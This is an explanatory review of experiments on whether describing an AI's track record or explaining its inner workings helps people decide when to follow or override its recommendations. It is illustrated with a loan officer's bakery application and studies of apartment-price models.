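# Explaining what an AI does or how it works: effects on human decisions

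## What the two kinds of explanation are and how decisions are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system produces a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Lenders, hospitals and courts work this way, usually because full automation would raise safety, legal or ethical objections. The arrangement depends on the person following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which people often fail to do. Designers have therefore added information to the recommendation. Some of it describes what the system does, such as how often it is right and on which cases it fails. Some of it describes how the system works, such as the factors it used or the reasons it gives, and this is the subject of the research field called explainable AI. Many experiments have tested whether either kind of information leads to better decisions. *Towards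 a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers, and more of them used simple statistical models than deep neural networks.

### One loan, two screens

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing a $15,000 loan application from a woman who opened a bakery last year. The bank's AI puts her chance of default at 70% and recommends refusal. The officer can follow the recommendation or lend anyway.

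One version of the screen adds two facts. Over the past three years, the system's predictions were right for 82 borrowers in 100. But among people self-employed for less than two years, only about 35 in 100 of those who scored near 70% defaulted. Both facts are output-focused information, which describes what an AI system does and covers its accuracy, typical errors, confidence and the results of its past advice. A clerk could compile both from old scores and repayment records without looking inside the model.

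The other version adds a bar chart showing that the baker's short credit history raised her score by 22 points, her existing debts raised it by 15, and her savings lowered it by 8. The chart is a mechanism-focused explanation, an account of how or why the system produced an output. Such an explanation may cover the system's internals, the factors it weighed or its reasoning.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) make much the same distinction in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They say explainable AI tries to describe why a system produced a certain output, while the information they propose describes what outputs it tends to produce. They consider the two compatible, and a bank could show both on one screen.

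Mechanism-focused screens can offer much more than a bar chart. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave participants in a loan experiment five tools for examining a recommendation. One plotted how a single feature, such as income, affects the model's predictions in general. Another ranked the features behind the current prediction. Participants could also look up the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, edit an applicant's details to see the resulting prediction, or trace the path through a decision tree that led to the result.

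Here are the common forms as they might look for the bakery loan, with invented figures.

| Form | What the officer would see | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure | Predictions were right for 82 borrowers in 100 | Output-focused |
| Behaviour description: how the AI performs on a recognisable group of cases | Of the newly self-employed who score near 70%, about 35 in 100 default | Output-focused |
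| Confidence | The model gives a 70% probability to its prediction of default | Output-focused, with a caveat |
| Outcome feedback: the right answer, after the decision | The café loan you approved in March last year has defaulted | Output-focused |
| Feature attribution: how much each input counted | Credit history +22, debts +15, savings −8 | Mechanism-focused |
| Visible model internals | The complete scoring formula or decision tree | Mechanism-focused |
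| Counterfactual explanation | For a loan of $11,000 the system would have recommended approval | Borderline |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the bakery is too new to carry more debt | Mechanism-focused in form, doubtful in substance |

Lai and colleagues instead separate information about a single prediction from information about the model as a whole. This is sensible for someone designing a screen, but each group mixes information about what the model does with information about how it works. The first includes both confidence scores and feature attributions, and the second includes both accuracy figures and complete decision trees. Feature attributions also appear in both groups, because they can be local (what counted for the baker) or global (what counts for applicants in general), although both versions describe how the model works.

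### Forms that sit on the border

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. Lai and colleagues class it as an explanation because it answers "why not?". But the officer could find the baker's counterfactual without access to the model's internals, by entering smaller and smaller loans until the recommendation changed. The counterfactual is a fact about the model's outputs, though people take it as a reason for them. It also does not show whether the recommendation was right.

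Confidence is a number the model calculates for one case, not a track record. It is output-focused because a bank can check it against outcomes. Of all the applicants who score 70%, about 70 in 100 should default. Statisticians call a system that passes this check calibrated. Lai and colleagues warn that some deep learning models produce overconfident probabilities, and a score that fails the check is little more than a report of a quantity inside the model. The baker's score fails because people like her default half as often as it implies, which the officer could not learn from the score.

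Written rationales raise a harder doubt, because a language model that recommends refusing a loan can also write fluent reasons that may not have driven its recommendation. Feature attributions raised a similar concern before language models did. Many come from a second procedure that approximates a complex model after the fact, and Lai and colleagues note concerns about how faithful such approximations are. Some experiments used material written by people instead. Human experts wrote the rationales in one study, and in eleven others in the survey the researchers made up the AI's output by hand, a method called "Wizard of Oz". A rationale with no tie to the model's computation is an argument about the loan. It may still be a good argument, because the officer can check whether the baker's debts are high regardless of what the model did.

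### Seeing a fact and being able to use it

Information can be easy to observe but no help with the decision. Cabrera and colleagues want behaviour descriptions to be actionable, meaning that they help a person decide both whether to override the AI and how. The overall accuracy figure is barely actionable, because it gives the officer no way to tell the baker from any other applicant and at most suggests following the system every time. It may also be out of date, because developers usually estimate accuracy on a sample they kept out of training, and Lai and colleagues point out that performance can shift once real cases start to differ from that data. The line about the newly self-employed is more actionable, because it gives the officer a reason to doubt this particular score and a figure to replace it with.

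People can act on mechanism-focused explanations too. If the chart shows that the score was based mainly on debts of $90,000, but the file lists $9,000, the officer knows that the score is wrong and in which direction.

In a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 online participants to decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right on eight of them. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each option, and a third saw how much each feature mattered to the model overall. Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with the feature weights and 70.9% with the predicted profit. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.14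 for predicted profit), so the pilot cannot establish that predicted profits do harm. It also gave no sign that they help, since accuracy stayed near 66% in every group. This is probably because the predicted profit or loss comes from the same model as the recommendation, so when the recommendation is wrong, the prediction repeats the error.

### Measuring the decision

Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is the simplest measure. It requires a right answer, which can be hard to establish in lending. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. For this reason, Jakubik and colleagues had to score their participants against estimated returns. Outcome feedback has the same gap, since an officer who refuses the baker will never learn that she would have repaid.

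Reliance is how much a person's decisions follow the AI's advice. Researchers often report an agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, or a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither rate depends on whether the AI was right. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

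To tell whether advice influenced a decision, researchers need the person's answer from before the advice arrived. Most now collect it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Suppose the officer's first decision is to lend, which is correct, and the AI wrongly recommends refusal. Switching is overreliance, and keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance. Now suppose the officer's first decision is to refuse, which is wrong, and the AI correctly recommends lending. Switching is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the first decision is underreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines these four outcomes and adds that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice, because the person might have reached the same decision alone. Other studies,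 including the one by Jakubik and colleagues, count every wrong recommendation a participant ends up following as overreliance, so overreliance rates from different papers are not always comparable.

The two-step procedure also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many workplaces people see the recommendation from the start, and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it.

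When the answer is a number, such as a probability or a price, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from the person's first estimate to the AI's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI estimate)

If the officer first estimates the baker's risk of default at 40%, the AI estimates 80%, and the officer then revises the estimate to 60%, the weight of advice is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice and 1 if the officer adopts it fully.

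The formula gives no result when the two starting estimates are equal, and it gives extreme values when they are close. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if a person overshoots the advice or moves away from it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, handled this by dropping cases where the gap was under five units and cutting the ratios off at 0 and 1. The resulting average weights were 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Such averages can mislead, because 0.5 may mean that everyone went halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore measures first whether people moved at all, and then how far those who moved went. The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the change made the estimate more accurate. The officer's move from 40%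 to 60% is an improvement if the true risk is 75% and a mistake if it is 35%.

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. He and colleagues, for instance, used five-point items from an established scale on trust in automation, with separate scores for how competent the system seems, how understandable and predictable it seems, and how much the person trusts it. Schoeffer and colleagues insist on separating this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may follow a system she distrusts.

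Complementarity, the most demanding standard, means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Definitions vary a little. Schoeffer and colleagues compare the pair only with the AI, whereas Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), compare it with whichever of the two is better alone. If the officer alone is right 80% of the time, the AI 70% and the pair 75%, the pair meets only Schoeffer and colleagues' definition. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the pairs met neither definition, because their average accuracy was 64.5% and the AI's alone was 70%.

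### Why more trust or more reliance is not a better decision

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had participants rate how they related to the AI on a scale that included questions about trust. People with higher scores made more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), but they also overrelied on the AI more (0.22). Both correlations are weak, and they are what one would expect if people who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

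The same amount of reliance on an AI can lead to different levels of accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions, in which the AI is right on seven and a person follows it on seven. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three errors, every final decision is right. If the person follows all three errors and four correct recommendations, they override the other three correct ones, and final accuracy is 40%. Depending on which seven recommendations the person follows, accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

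Accuracy can mislead in the other direction, by rising when the person has learned nothing about the AI's errors. Take someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows a fixed share of it at random. If *f* is that share and *a* is the AI's accuracy, then for yes-or-no decisions

expected accuracy = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on decisions with two options, and people are as likely to follow its wrong advice as its right advice. If they follow 70% of its advice, they will decide correctly 58% of the time, and if they follow 90%, that rises to 66%. Any display that makes people follow the advice more often will therefore seem to improve their decisions, as long as the AI is right more often than not.

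In the study by He and colleagues, 306 participants agreed with the AI in 74% of final decisions without explanations and in 85% to 89% with one of four explanation interfaces. Accuracy was 62% without explanations and 63% to 67% with them, which was not a significant difference. For these agreement rates, the formula predicts accuracy of about 60% without explanations and 64% to 66% with them, so blind compliance would have produced roughly the same small gain. Consistent with this, participants who started out right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, but only 11% to 29% of the time with them. Participants who started out wrong when the AI was right switched 35% of the time without explanations and 48% to 60% of the time with them, though the rise was significant for only one interface.

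Guo and colleagues formalize this difference by splitting the loss in decision quality into two parts. One comes from following the AI too much or too little overall, and the other comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is more accurate from cases where the person is. An explanation can reduce the first part without changing the second.

Two forms of help can also lead to similar accuracy even when people differ in how often they follow the AI's correct predictions and recover from its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 experiment, people who saw explanations from a language model followed 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw predicted probabilities followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the recovery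 figures are descriptive. An organisation that cares most about catching the AI's mistakes would still have reason to prefer the probabilities.

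## Theory: when knowing how a system works helps people use it

In the early 1980s, psychologists were asking whether people use a machine better when they know how it works. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, noted that people have two strong and opposite intuitions about this. One is that such knowledge must be valuable, and the other is that it hardly matters. The telephone network seemed to support the second, since almost everyone could place a call but very few people could explain how the network connected it.

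A mental model is the understanding of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do and decide how to act. Kieras and Bovair used the term more narrowly, for knowledge of how a device works inside. They studied when that knowledge helps people use the device, and their answer also applies to explanations of AI.

### Ten procedures, with and without a diagram

The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In some malfunctions, another combination of settings would still make the light flash, while in others the correct response was to report a fault and switch off.

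Half the participants, the rote group, learned only the steps. The other half, the layout group, first studied a diagram and a few pages of text that presented the panel as the weapons control of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and then to the weapon from whichever accumulator the operator selected. They all had to pass a quiz on this before starting the training in the procedures, which was identical for both groups.

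The layout group needed 194 seconds per procedure on average, and the rote group needed 270. In three later tests, two on the same day and one after a week, the layout group used a correct procedure on 80% of trials and the rote group on 67%. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some procedures inefficient, so that a shortcut was possible on 25% of test trials. The layout group took a shortcut on 10% of all trials, and the rote group on 2%.

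In one of these shortcuts, the operator reports a fault immediately if the booster's light stays dark after the power comes on, because no energy can reach the weapon. The training had people set the selector and press the firing button first, which took seven steps when four were enough. Someone who knows from the diagram that all the power passes through the booster can see that the extra steps are pointless.

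The two groups' training times differed significantly on only three of the ten procedures. Two of those were the ones in which people first had to switch to the other accumulator because the selected one had failed. On one of these two, the rote group took 380 seconds and the layout group 137. The diagram makes using the spare accumulator an obvious step in what would otherwise be an arbitrary series of settings.

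Studying the layout and passing the quiz took about 1,141 seconds but saved about 760 seconds over all ten procedures, so the layout group's total training took more than six minutes longer. If the saving per procedure had stayed the same, the group would have needed about fifteen procedures to make up the time.

The layout group also more often made the mistake of giving up without pressing the firing button, because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors (roughly 49) and 5% of the rote group's (roughly 15). Kieras and Bovair accepted that knowing the layout can impair some aspects of performance.

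At other times people had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. In one malfunction the weapon itself was broken. The light for the main accumulator was on, which meant that the accumulator was working. If the weapon still didn't fire, the fault had to be in the weapon, and switching to the other accumulator couldn't help. About 80% of the layout group tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the rote group. Everyone in the layout group had passed the quiz, although the meaning of that light was one of the points they had found hardest.

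In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Five had studied the layout, which reduced the searching they had to do. On their first run through the malfunctions, they tried 9.2 actions per situation, compared with 23.1 for the five without the layout. People without it worked through the controls from left to right, and some decided that the device was random or that the experimenter was tricking them. With practice, this group eventually learned the same procedures, and by their third run they needed only 8.2 actions, about as few as the layout group on its second run (8.4).

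Ten people is a very small sample, and the panel gave them quick feedback, which many users of AI lack. A light flashed within seconds if they had got it right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so practice is a much weaker substitute for explanation in lending than it was on the panel.

### Which facts about the device mattered

Kieras and Bovair explained these results by proposing that knowing how a device works helps only if people can infer from it how to operate the device. The knowledge can therefore be superficial and incomplete, as long as it covers the parts that matter for the user's goal. It helps little when the procedures are simple or the user has practised them well, and it can do harm if the user misunderstands it.

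The journal version of the study, published in 1984, briefly described a further experiment that tested this explanation. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, reported it in full. Thirty people, not counting nine whose data Kieras discarded, had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations. What they had read beforehand varied:

| What people read first | Mean actions tried per situation |
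|---|---|
| Which controls affect which parts, with the *Star Trek* story | 6.3 |
| Which controls affect which parts, with neutral names and no account of what the parts do | 6.3 |
| The story and its invented physics, with nothing about the controls | 17.7 |
| Nothing about the inside of the device | 24.3 |

The useful information was the pattern of connections. People did no worse without the story and the purpose of each part, as long as they knew which switch sat on which path. The people who read about the physics had a text of similar length on matter, antimatter and the storage of energy in rings, with its own diagram and quiz. They did somewhat better than people who had read nothing, but the effect of the story was not statistically significant, and each of these two groups had only five members.

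The physics text gives a fairly deep explanation of how the device works, but it failed because nobody could work out from it how to set the selector. A loan officer who sits through a lesson on how neural networks learn from past loans has a similar problem. She may understand all of it and still not know what to do with the bakery application. To be useful in the way the wiring diagram was, an explanation would have to connect something she can see in the file with the chance that the recommendation is wrong.

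The comparison with AI has limits. The panel always behaved as its diagram implied, whereas an AI's recommendation is right only some of the time. The diagram was also accurate and took less than twenty minutes to learn. Many feature attributions only approximate the model they describe, and no short diagram of a large neural network exists. Kieras and Bovair warned that a system may be so complex that learning how it works brings no advantage.

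### Feeling that one understands

People often misjudge whether they have understood an explanation. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this error the illusion of explanatory depth. People with this illusion believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again during these steps.

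The ratings fell after people tried to explain, by about half a standard deviation (0.49) according to an estimate based on two of the original studies. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films, and there was no drop for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. People seem to know fairly well whether they can carry out a procedure, but they are much worse at judging whether they can explain a mechanism.

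Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. Someone who says she understands zippers may only mean that she can use one. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this by asking 83 students about a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding, as in the original study, and others first rated their understanding of the physical workings. The more specific question shrank the illusion for the zipper and removed it for the pump.

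*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) found a similar confusion using photographs. The study asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 among students who saw each device whole and 4.22 among those who saw it with its parts exposed. But this confusion can't fully explain the illusion. Zemla and Corral point out that Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates.

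Expertise may not protect people from overestimating their understanding either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also suggests that easy answers from search engines and AI could strengthen this illusion, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

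None of these experiments tested AI explanations, but they give a reason to be careful with a common kind of evidence, people's own reports that an explanation helped them understand. An officer who says a bar chart helped her understand the model may only feel that she understands it. Zemla and Corral mention an earlier study in which people felt they understood a neuroscience finding better when it came with brain images than when a bar graph carried the same information. A better test would be to give the officer ten new applications and ask her where the model is likely to go wrong. Kieras and Bovair's participants faced a similar test each time they used the panel.

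### When to follow the AI

In AI-assisted decisions, a person has to infer a simple procedure for when to follow the AI and when to override it. Suppose the loan officer has reached her own answer and then sees the AI's. Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right on a case like this one, and *q* her own chance. She should follow the AI only if *p* is greater than *q*.

The rule also holds when she already knows that the two answers differ. The probability *p* is the chance that both are right plus the chance that only the AI is, and *q* is the chance that both are right plus the chance that only she is. The chance that both are right cancels out, so if *p* is greater than *q*, the AI is also more likely than she is to be right when they disagree.

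This version of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a defaulted loan costs the bank far more than a lost customer, the officer should compare expected losses instead of chances of being right.

It follows that information about the AI improves her decisions only if it changes whose answer she uses on at least some cases. Suppose the information sorts the cases into groups, and she already makes the best choice she can without it. Then

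value of the information = (sum over groups of: share of cases × the larger of *p* and *q* in that group) − (the larger of *p* and *q* overall)

If the AI is better than the officer in every group, or worse in every group, the value is zero.

Take 100 loan applications, again with invented figures. The AI is right 95% of the time on 80 of them. The other 20 come from people who have been self-employed for less than two years, and the AI is right only 30% of the time on those. The officer is right 70% of the time on both groups. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions.

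| Applications | Always follow the AI | Never follow it | Follow it only on the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the AI is strong | 76 | 56 | 76 |
| 20 where the AI is weak | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| All 100 | 82 | 70 | 90 |

An officer who knows only that the AI is right 82% of the time does best to follow it always. If she had been ignoring it, that figure is worth 12 more correct decisions. If she was following it already, the figure is worth nothing. Knowing about the newly self-employed is worth another 8, all of them among the 20 weak cases. (If the only options are to approve or refuse, she could also do the opposite of what the AI recommends on those 20 and be right 70% of the time, which happens to match her own judgement.)

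Learning about a weakness in the AI does not always give people a reason to change how they use it. If the AI were right on 75% of the newly self-employed instead of 30%, it would still do much worse on them than on everyone else, but better than the officer. She would make 91 correct decisions by always following it and 90 by deciding those 20 cases herself. A more skilled colleague who is right 85% of the time should still decide them herself, since she would then make 93 correct decisions. So whether a fact about the AI is useful can depend on the officer's own accuracy. Each officer therefore also needs some idea of how accurate she is, which information about the AI doesn't provide.

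The officer must also recognise the weak cases. With the original figures, each weak case she takes over adds 0.4 of a correct decision on average, because her accuracy there is 70% and the AI's is 30%. Each strong case she takes over by mistake loses 0.25. If she spots 15 of the 20 weak cases but also takes over 10 strong ones, she gains 6 and loses 2.5, which leaves 85.5 correct decisions instead of 90. If she takes over 24 strong ones, the losses cancel the gain of 6.

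### Getting the same gain from an explanation

The arithmetic is the same however the officer finds out about the 20 cases. She could read in a behaviour description that the AI does badly on people who have been self-employed for less than two years. Such a description leaves people little to infer, but only experiments can show whether they act on it.

A mechanism-focused explanation can lead her to the same result, but she has to do more of the reasoning herself. Suppose the screen shows that the score depends mostly on the length of an applicant's business credit history. The officer knows that even good new businesses have short histories. She concludes that the model is probably too harsh on people like the baker, and decides those 20 applications herself. If she trusts the AI on the rest, she gets 90 right, the same as with the behaviour description.

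Now suppose the chart looks much the same for every applicant, with credit history first, debts second and savings third. She has learned something true about the model, but she still can't tell the 20 weak cases from the 80 strong ones. Her best policy is still to follow every recommendation, and she gets 82 right. Adding more factors to the chart would help only if one of them distinguished the weak cases. Like the invented physics in Kieras's experiment, this chart describes how the system works without helping her use it.

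Even a helpful explanation leaves more room for error than a behaviour description does. The officer has to notice that credit history dominates the score, connect this with what she knows about new businesses, and judge how much it matters. She may infer from the chart that the AI is weaker on the newly self-employed, but she can't tell whether it is right about 30% of them or 75%, and if it is 75% she should keep following it. She could also read too much into the chart and override good recommendations because a factor looks odd. The layout group made a similar mistake when they gave up on a panel that would have worked.

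An explanation can also help with a single application, even if it doesn't identify a group of cases where the model is weak. For example, the chart might show that the model used the wrong figure for the baker's debts. The gain depends on how often such errors occur and how long it takes to check for them.

In theory, explaining how a system works has the clearest advantage over describing its behaviour when no track record exists. Kieras and Bovair expected knowledge of a device's inner workings to matter mainly when the procedures people had learned no longer applied, as with an unfamiliar device, a malfunction or a new goal. Similarly, a bank that starts lending to a kind of business it has never served has no repayment records from which to describe how its model behaves with such borrowers. But someone who knows how heavily the model relies on credit history could suspect a problem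 before the first loan defaults.

An analyst, rather than the loan officer, could draw the inference once, check it as repayments come in, and give every officer a one-line warning. Kieras and Bovair described a similar division of labour at some makers of word processors, whose manuals explained how to get the job done but not how the system worked. They thought this policy was not far wrong, since many people learned to use the machines in a reasonable time, but they also thought many of the users' difficulties came from not knowing how the system worked.

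## Experiments that reveal the inside of the model

In theory, people who see a model's formula can work out where the model goes wrong. To test whether they do, researchers can give all participants the same predictions but show the formula to only some of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used this design with predictions of apartment prices in four experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; final version 2021). They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data.

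### The same prices from a clear model and a black box

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Most had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other used eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. For each version, one group saw these amounts (a clear model) and another saw only the resulting price (a black box). A fifth group had no model.

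The researchers built the two versions to give the same prices for the apartments they wanted to compare, and every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the model looked.

Participants first practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's predicted price, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price, so even the black-box groups had a short track record to judge the model by. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for the first ten of these twelve, which had ordinary layouts.

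| Version of the model | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and the model's price | Gap between own estimate and the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
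| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing the model's price, as the researchers had expected. But people who saw the long formula were worse at it than those who saw the black boxes. They could have come close to the exact answer by doing the arithmetic, but most evidently didn't.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The gap between their own estimates and the model's price was about the same for the short formula as for the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped, because its average error on these ten apartments was smaller than its users'. Having a model reduced people's average error by roughly $90,000. Across the four ways of presenting the model, average error differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

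People who saw the short formula said they were more confident in the model's predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. The results on how well people guessed the model's price and how closely they followed it were much the same in both experiments.

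### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a large mistake by the model. Both had too many bathrooms for their size, which led the model to overprice them. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's price.

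Clear models made people worse at correcting such mistakes, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to make the mistakes easier to notice. For the invented apartment, the average estimates were $1.48 million and $1.38 million in the two groups with a clear model, and $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two with a black box. People without a model gave lower estimates than all four groups. In the second experiment, which used lower prices, the averages were $146,000 and $136,000 with a clear model and $132,000 and $122,000 with a black box.

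The invented apartment has no real price, so judging the lower estimates to be better means assuming, reasonably, that a third bathroom adds little value to such a small home. For the real apartment, people with a clear model estimated the actual sale price less accurately than people with a black box, and people with no model were more accurate than those who had one.

The researchers had used the formula to find this weakness. It put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, so they designed an apartment to exploit that. The participants with a clear model had the same $350,000 figure on their screens, but they were pricing one apartment after another and had no particular reason to look for faults. This supports leaving the search for such faults to an analyst who can warn everyone else.

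### Information overload and anchoring

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model. They then saw the model's prediction for each apartment and revised their estimates. Comparing the two estimates gave the weight of advice, which did not differ significantly between the short formula and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.21). Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

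In this experiment, the clear models did no detectable harm. People with a clear model corrected the mistake on the three-bathroom apartment about as well as people with a black box (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change.

One is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. When the model overpriced an apartment, people who saw its short formula guessed its price well, so their guesses were high. People with a black box guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Those low guesses then pulled their own estimates down, toward the correct price. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate.

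The other is information overload. A formula adds figures to the screen, and people looking at them may not notice that the apartment is strange. In the third experiment, everyone had already considered each apartment without a model to distract them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, did not ask people to guess the model's price, which removed that source of anchoring. Everyone saw the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. Half of each group also saw a message in red whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates for two invented apartments, both of which the model overpriced.

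| Apartment | Clear, no message | Black box, no message | Clear, with message | Black box, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with a clear model again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people with a black box did. They made no guesses of their own, so anchoring on such guesses cannot explain this. With the message, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment, as one would expect if the formula had been distracting people from the layout.

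The evidence for overload is indirect, since nobody measured where participants were looking. The message also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, so it may have worked partly as a hint to lower the price. The formula may also have persuaded people as well as distracting them. In a small pilot for the third experiment, people who had used the short formula began to make first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it. They seem to have picked up the model's value for a bathroom from earlier apartments and started using it themselves. This is useful on ordinary apartments, but someone who has accepted $350,000 per bathroom has less reason to object when the model applies that value three times.

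Based on these results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. They had not tested all of these suggestions.

### Adding reasons to a single prediction

Few real systems show users a complete formula. An explanation of a single prediction usually contains less detail, so it might avoid the overload.

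*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested short rules of this kind. A rule names a few facts that are enough to produce the model's prediction, almost regardless of the other facts. For the bakery loan, the rule might be that the model predicts default whenever a business is under two years old and owes more than $50,000. In the study, 300 online workers each made 50 yes-or-no judgements and learned the right answer after each one. Half judged whether people in census data had a high income, a task the AI got right about 84% of the time. The other half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, which the AI got right about 69% of the time. Within each half, one group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule.

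On the income task, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, whether or not it came with a rule. Adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the prediction alone nor the prediction with a rule made a significant difference. People working on their own were right 63.7% of the time on that task, and the AI was only about five percentage points more accurate.

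The rules had no significant effect on overreliance either. People could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some extent, since they followed the correct ones more often, but the rules didn't improve this. Alufaisan and colleagues did not report a measure of trust in the AI, but they found that adding a rule did not raise people's confidence in their own decisions. Ten out of 100 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 4 out of 100 who also saw a rule. These numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm, but the researchers had predicted the opposite result.

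With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so the rules may have helped a little. Its results also show how easy it is to overestimate the benefit of an explanation. If the researchers had compared the group that saw rules with only the group that had no AI, the rules would have appeared to improve results on the income task, even though the prediction could have produced most or all of that gain.

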